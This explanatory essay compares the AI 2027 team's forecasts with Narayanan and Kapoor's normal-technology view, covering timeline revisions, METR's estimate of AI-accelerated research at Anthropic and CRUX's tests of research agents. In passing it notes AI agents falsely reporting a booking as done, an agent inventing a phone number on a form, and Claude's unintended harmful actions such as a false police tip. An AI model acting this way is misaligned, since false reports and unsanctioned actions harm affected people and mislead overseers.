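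Participants at the workshop had disagreed about whether disclosure should be compulsory, but in the joint statement both teams want the law to require it, at least for safety measures. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent safety researchers.

The heading of the point about critical systems says that AIs "must not make important decisions", but the text applies only to current systems. The *AI 2027* team, which is more afraid of AI, adds in a footnote that handing over important decisions may make sense one day, once someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect controlling AI to remain a large part of what people do.

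The comparison with the internet only sets a minimum, so someone who expects a second internet and someone who fears human extinction could both sign that point. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, but at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. *AI 2027* predicts that an internet-sized change will lead very quickly to AI that matters more than any earlier technology.

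### How much depends on the definition of strong AGI

The essay calls strong AGI "humans in the cloud". The claim that AI will be normal until strong AGI arrives is partly true by definition. Until AI can do virtually everything, some work is left for people, and in AI research the steps that aren't automated slow the rest.

The definition does not determine how much they hold it back. The two teams also predict that people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks, that research will speed up but not dramatically, and that industries will hand work over to AI gradually. An AI system that was superhuman at AI research but still mediocre at law or medicine could prove these predictions wrong without being strong AGI.

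The superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027* is almost exactly such a system, since it needs to excel only at AI research. The *AI 2027* team addresses this in another footnote, writing that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the last jobs take a long time to automate. That exception covers the start of the intelligence explosion, so the teams agree less about the explosion than the heading implies.

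The claim that strong AGI would not be normal also follows largely from the definition, since such a system would be better than people at moving on to new tasks. But in agreeing to it, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the normal-technology view will have failed or will no longer be useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Elsewhere in the essay, they predict that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. These commitments are unusually definite for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had recently declined to write a dated scenario of their own.

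The teams might still disagree about whether strong AGI had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. They think scaling up language models in a laboratory won't produce it, because it needs feedback from the real world.

If a company announced in 2028 that an internal model had beaten top experts on every test so far, Lifland could reasonably call the model strong AGI. Narayanan could reply that it does not qualify because it has not yet been proven in a hospital or a courtroom. Both positions are consistent with the phrase "developed and deployed" until the company puts the model into use.

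One reader asked in the comments what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay has no answer to this, but its authors promise at the end to keep working together on metrics for telling the two futures apart.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

According to the heading of the benchmark forecast, most existing tests will "likely" saturate soon, meaning that AI will match or exceed human experts on them. The detailed version is more cautious, with saturation "possible" by 2027 or 2028. It covers every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, from exam questions to programming and AI research tasks. A single system would have to match or exceed experts on all of them without special tuning for each.

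By December 2026, this forecast was on track. AI had largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who had slightly overestimated it. The forecast still has one or two years to run, and a single unsolved benchmark could prevent it from coming true in full.

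Even complete success on the benchmarks would not settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure the ability they are supposed to. An AI system could fix software problems in a test better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They treat two task sets, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

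For ordinary software, the evidence from 2026 favors Narayanan and Kapoor. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review it all. Narayanan similarly observed in a 2026 note that AI wrote nearly all the code on many teams, but that these teams released software only moderately faster and it was unclear whether users were better off.

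METR estimated that Anthropic's progress in AI research had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI assistance. This estimate favors the view in *AI 2027*, but according to Salvaggio, METR based it on how fast benchmark scores had improved. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure real ability has the same reason to doubt the estimated doubling.

### Flights to Paris

The two teams wrote that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may pick a flight at an inconvenient hour but won't send a customer to London, they wrote, while an AI agent might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had booked the flight. They explained that a system can do well on average and still behave far worse than any person in rare cases. The *AI 2027* team thought developers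 would fix such flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer.

Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude describes errors of roughly this kind. AI Forecast Ledger lists 20 visa form submissions, some of them incomplete applications sent through a State Department website, and a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a homicide. These were harmful actions rather than omissions like the imagined travel agent's, but all are rare, bizarre mistakes that a competent person would be unlikely to make.

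The forecast was holding up at the end of 2026, but it is hard to see how it could fail, because it only predicts what would not surprise its authors and is compatible with AI either succeeding or failing in 2029. It is more useful as a record of their uncertainty, and the *AI 2027* team has since become much less uncertain. In November 2026 they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If they still expect that, they should be quite surprised by an AI system that can't book a flight two years later.

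### Whether AI has discovered new science

The essay also predicts that in early 2029 AI "will not be able to independently discover new science." In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. More proofs followed quickly, including some from Google.

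Read loosely, the forecast means that AI will not find important new knowledge that people had failed to find. On that reading, it turned out to be wrong more than two years before its target date. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

On a strict reading, the proof was not produced "independently," because Alpöge shares the credit, and it is not "science," because mathematics doesn't depend on experiments. This reading requires an AI system to choose a question about the natural world, test possible answers and reach a new result with nobody directing it. The proofs of 2026 do not meet that standard, so on this reading the forecast has not been proved wrong.

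The strict reading fits the rest of the essay better. In the same sentence, the essay predicts that people will still do most jobs, and elsewhere it describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that cannot work alone for long. That description allows for a mathematician proving a theorem with an extraordinarily good tool. The result is also easier to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory than a new drug would be, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for feedback from the outside world.

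But the strict reading makes the forecast very hard to refute. If one human collaborator is enough to disqualify a discovery, AI could do nearly all the intellectual work in a field for years without counting as an independent discoverer. The forecast would have been a better test if either team had specified a kind of result and a maximum amount of human involvement.

### The dates that moved twice

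The forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 is easier to check against its authors' beliefs, because the *AI 2027* team has been publishing its timelines for years. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The table gives two of the authors' medians for strong AGI, mostly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

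| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Work began on *AI 2027* |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | They published *AI 2027* |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | They corrected their model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | They signed the joint statement |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | They had just released a new model |

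Larsen's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in November. Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing 2027, previously the most likely year, with the new medians or with output from the new model.

The joint statement said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed to this in April 2025, when he thought strong AGI more likely than not by some point in 2028. By November his median was 2030, the latest it had been in about five years. Even then, the essay says, the *AI 2027* side agreed with the forecast "only barely".

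Their dates had moved later mainly because they found problems in their own reasoning. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains why, with Lifland's estimates, the model's date for a superhuman coder moved five years later. About two years of that delay came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated the speed of partly automated research.

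Another year came from treating computing power for experiments as a separate limit on research. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about one more year, and updated estimates of other quantities added the last. Erdil and other skeptics had long emphasized diminishing returns and the need for experiments. The modelers had therefore moved toward the skeptics' view of how an intelligence explosion would work, whether or not the skeptics had persuaded them.

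In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

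By August the group preferred to forecast this milestone from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes in its simplest model that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the waiting time is:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be late 2027.

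The starting value is just as uncertain. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because enthusiastic AI users had been less willing to take part. If uplift starts at 4 and the shorter doubling time holds, the wait would be only nine months.

According to the same update, *AI 2027* had been right about the automation of coding in early 2026. But it had also predicted that China would bring its AI projects together under state control, which had apparently not happened, and its largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that Kokotajlo predicts technology better than politics.

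### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from it that AI assistance was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Kokotajlo had forecast the earliest dates in the group, but in August even his version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. He had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent.

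After comparing several methods, everyone who wrote the update now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress by much.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
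| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speedup per point on a general index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but several of the calculations use data about Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker support than five independent methods would provide. The dates are also sensitive to that data. The full model's date moved later when the group also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the lower end, AI's contribution would be small enough to remove much of the surprise.

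The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI is close to the joint statement's definition of strong AGI. An author at 65 percent has clearly abandoned the forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Even an author at 35 percent has probably abandoned it, because another year of very fast research in 2028 would raise the chance of arrival before 2029. Twelve months after the two teams published this shared forecast, the *AI 2027* side no longer held it.

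The comparison is inexact because the group's forecasts since August 2026 have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, while the joint statement contains no such condition. Before then, the group had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. If governments or companies slow AI down and strong AGI has not arrived by early 2029, the shared forecast will come true without supporting either team's reasons for it.

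Outside reactions varied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. He worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought they should have changed their minds months earlier, since AI companies had been describing their internal progress all along.

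*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises the objection that bears most directly on the joint statement. Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings but pointed out that they concern the automation of AI research. People who expect strong AGI to arrive late mostly dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything, which METR did not study. He also suspected that some of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments.

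Tadepalli is right that the new evidence leaves the skeptics' main argument intact, because faster research at Anthropic does not show that strong AGI can do without real-world feedback. The evidence does weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that recursive self-improvement is far away. It is therefore a good reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner, but a weaker reason to move up the expected date of strong AGI by as much.

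### Narayanan's exception for a discontinuity

Narayanan had already addressed such a development in his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, which AI as Normal Technology published. He called his framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause, though he was not very worried about it.

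The exception is consistent with the concessions he and Kapoor had already made about recursive self-improvement and strong AGI. But it means that the framework, which describes how AI spreads if there is no explosion, cannot also be evidence that there will be no explosion. Narayanan needs separate arguments for that claim, such as the difficulty of automating all of research.

He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Together, the two claims mean that the exception depends on what happens outside the laboratory. If Anthropic built a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and hospitals, courts and factories carried on much as before, Kokotajlo would say that the discontinuity had begun, but Narayanan could say that it had not occurred.

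They would give people very different advice in the meantime. Narayanan told his audience that someone who expects AI to replace all human work within a few years might sensibly try to get rich first. He expects AI to amplify what people can do, so he recommended building skills that complement it. He said that people who chose money and were wrong would have missed perhaps the best time in history to learn.

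The two sides drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's figures on the automation of its own research tasks. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan pointed out that the share of tasks at level 5, the highest level of automation, was still zero, and that even level 5 seemed to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, not an AI system that builds its successor. He expected AI to take over any task that people could specify clearly, but people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, so human work would remain a bottleneck even at 100 percent task automation.

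Narayanan thinks that bottleneck is desirable because it gives people regular opportunities to check what AI is doing. In his view, fully closed-loop self-improvement could remove those opportunities, and it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Lifland and colleagues want to go much further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Both positions build on the joint statement's last point, that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion and that the public should learn about AI progress quickly.

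## Tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) has produced the closest thing so far to the metrics promised in the joint statement. Kapoor and Narayanan run the project with colleagues at Princeton, and their co-authors come from Stanford, Johns Hopkins, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Helen Toner, who co-organized the Georgetown workshop, co-authored both of the project's 2026 papers. Nobody from the *AI 2027* team co-authored either, so CRUX can't be shown to be the promised joint work, and it is safer to treat it as a test designed mainly by people on one side.

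### Evaluations in real settings

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Tasks precise enough to score automatically can also be trained for, so scores may rise faster than useful ability. An agent can also fail a task for a trivial reason, such as being blocked by a website's test for bots. Benchmarks also don't show what an agent could do with a generous budget, because nobody will spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks.

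They propose adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a single score. This method can show the most an agent can do under good conditions, but not how often it would succeed. It is also a poor way to rank models, because two runs of one model may differ more than two models do.

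In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, it had to sign the software, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it lost track of some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, including only $25 for development. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the review form.

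Publishing an app takes many more steps than booking a flight to Paris, a task both teams thought AI might still fail at in 2029. But their prediction was about reliability, and one success with people standing by is little evidence of that.

### Two research questions and six days

The second experiment, published in August 2026, is much more directly relevant to the dispute about an intelligence explosion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer a real research question well enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

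Other researchers had submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but an acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question. The setup also resembles a common account of how recursive self-improvement would begin, in which researchers hand whole projects to agents and judge whether the results are useful.

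Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data such a model was built to handle. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped decide how much computing power the agents would need.

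Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, connected to a computer through OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits, a separate allowance for renting chips, and access to the open web. It could get reviews of its drafts from a subagent and three outside AI reviewing tools. The agents had five days. When they submitted drafts that their own reviewer still rated "weak reject", the researchers gave them a sixth day.

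The human graders rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. The only technical obstacle they failed to overcome was a bug in OpenClaw. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The graders also found a few minor results interesting. For example, the personas agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly,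 as training on the answers themselves can.

Before the runs, the researchers asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median probability that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30 percent. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors, which was too pessimistic. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick their results. Instead, the agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

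### How the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure from the logs. The most basic was poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The agents tested good ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped the ideas when those tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. The tabular agent tried a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

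A second weakness was creative problem solving. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later criticized. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

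The agents were also bad at backtracking. The tabular agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never changed its approach again. It could have handed the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but rarely did. The experiment may have contributed to this by requiring a paper and not letting the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing.

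They also managed time and money poorly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. As the days passed, they stopped following instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

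These failures have different implications for forecasts. Developers might fix the last two by training agents on longer projects or giving them better software for tracking deadlines and instructions. Judgment about which results are worth having is harder to train, and it is closer to what Narayanan expects people to keep contributing. The study can't cleanly separate the two kinds of failure, since an agent that has lost track of its deadline may abandon a good idea for that reason alone. Its co-authors disagreed about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to settle on a conclusion too early.

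To check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier failures, the researchers repeated the tabular experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first had mostly used artificial shifts. But its experiments were also too small, and it made no novel contribution. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues count this as another case of poor resource management, although the first two agents had finished with money left over. Categories this broad can easily make a second run seem to reproduce the failures of the first.

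### How much two cases can show

The main limitation is the small number of cases, with only two research questions and five runs, including two pilots. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. The graders also co-authored the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the CRUX core team, co-wrote the original tabular paper.

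These two papers would probably have failed under blind grading too, given their length and the number of faults that even AI reviewers found. Blind grading would matter more for a borderline paper, where a grader's preference for one approach could decide the result.

The difficulty of the test is also hard to judge without a human comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing time. Nobody asked other skilled researchers to attempt the same questions in six days, and some of them might have produced a paper that deserved rejection. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the graders objected to the choice of experiments rather than their number, and that the agents left resources unused. This is a good answer for the first two runs but a weaker one for the third, which ran out of money.

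The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews, survey answers and much of the material from the runs so others could check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question that was still unpublished.

Both models were soon out of date, and by late September Anthropic had moved on to Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-up experiments on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. However, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so a test of the public version could understate what the company's own researchers can use. In the pilots, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and wrote much worse papers, but its main failures were the same, which suggests that some weaknesses persist even as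 the papers improve.

### METR's longer tasks

METR, the organization whose time horizons are among the most widely cited evidence for rapid progress, extended its measurements in November 2026. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the model has at least an 80 percent chance only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, since 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8.

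The curve is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a newly hired professional could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

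METR considered time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older set of tasks, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models had a 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

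Models were less impressive on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review story, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so their weaker performance now does not imply that they have stopped getting better at open-ended work.

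Correcting a statistical problem with the time horizon supports those who expect rapid progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in task length is equally hard. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed through the easy range by March 2025, so the doublings since then required more improvement than some of the earlier ones. This strengthens the evidence of progress on checkable tasks, but provides no evidence about tasks that aren't checkable.

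### Inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which prompted the *AI 2027* team to bring its dates forward, examined whether AI was speeding up research at a real company, regardless of what it could do alone. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

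The published estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

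Applying METR's 80 percent share to these figures gives an estimate of AI's own contribution. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, the increase was 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72. AI assistance alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the speedup Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. With the lower estimate of 1.4 and the same share, the speedup would be only about 1.3. The result therefore depends at least as much on which models are included as on the guess about AI's share.

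Some of the estimated acceleration comes from internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could still be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend, but outsiders can't check these data points, which are the most important ones.

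According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets if overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra had joined METR by then but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted material.

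Her conclusion may be right, but METR estimated the pace of progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to capabilities overall. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, a doubling on well-specified tasks could come with a smaller change overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold unnoticed.

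### Why checkable and open-ended tasks give different pictures

Part of the difference comes from training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successes, is easier to use when a computer can recognize them. A computer can test a program or check a calculation, but it can't easily tell whether a research direction was worth choosing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, and those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. The fourth showed no acceleration. It tested models without outside tools, a setup that had received less attention in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a change.

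Checkable tasks also give an agent more feedback while it works. It can try something else when its program fails a test and continue when its score rises. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as an answer, and they accepted one too soon. METR had seen a milder version of this in its own work, where agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

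The agents may instead have failed because the task was too long. The original papers took months of work. If one person's share of the central question took three months full-time, that would be about 500 hours, far more than METR's 27-hour horizon in November. From METR's trend alone, one would therefore have expected the agents to fail in August. Reaching 500 hours would take a little over four more doublings of the horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 15 months, until early 2028.

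The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the agents failed because the projects were too long, they should succeed at shadow evaluations soon. If they failed because the work required judgment, being able to complete longer checkable tasks may not help much. METR's failed attempts to get useful evaluation designs from AI are some evidence for the second explanation, since designing an evaluation can take much less time than producing a conference paper. The agents' tendency to stop early is also some evidence for it, but an agent that has never had to manage six days of work may stop early because the project is long.

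In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts for many of the same reasons as the human graders, which hints that the gap could close. If AI can judge research reliably before it can do it well, developers could use its verdicts as rewards and train models on open-ended questions much as they train them on code. Bloggers also dispute whether research can be checked this way. Kirgis and colleagues saw the possibility but could not test it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside tools had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that advice too much weight.

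### What each camp infers

Skeptics expect open-ended work to be the part of research that will still need people. The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further and thinks that even checkable progress looks smaller inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's method with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. An extrapolation for the best models in September gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (which implies about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

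A gap that size is hard to explain away completely, but the numbers don't measure quite the same thing. METR's 27 hours is for 50 percent success, so an extrapolation that gives almost as long a horizon at 80 percent is more optimistic than METR's own result for public models. METR also timed people who were new to the task. An employee who knows the project would finish the same work faster, so an internal horizon would be shorter even if the AI were equally capable. Naam lists other objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks employees tried may have been impossible.

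People who expect an explosion put more weight on what has already happened. Mowshowitz stresses that METR reported no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's pace from increasing further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. On this view, whether an agent can write a good conference paper alone matters little if it can already make human researchers much faster. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the skills they tested may not be the most important ones, because companies might make a lot of progress by improving models against well-specified targets.

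The two sets of results are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 41 percent of the work instantly and none of the rest, research would run about 1.7 times as fast. AI could therefore have produced the acceleration METR found without being able to do any of the open-ended work. But if AI remained unable to do that work, further gains would be small unless the automated share kept growing. The current speed of research is therefore weak evidence about how much faster it can get.

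Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who takes an intelligence explosion seriously, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings suggest that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, and the third a little stronger.

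He is least sure about the second step, which a shortage of chips could still limit. He thinks a doubling of speed without a matching acceleration in the supply of chips rules out the most pessimistic views, on which extra labor hardly helps. It does not rule out a somewhat higher limit. Erdil and Barnett's estimate from American manufacturing, for instance, implied a limit of about five times today's speed, and a twofold acceleration would not have reached it. Davidson describes himself as less convinced of an explosion than the *AI 2027* team and expects AI progress to become two to three times faster after full automation even if it does not keep accelerating.

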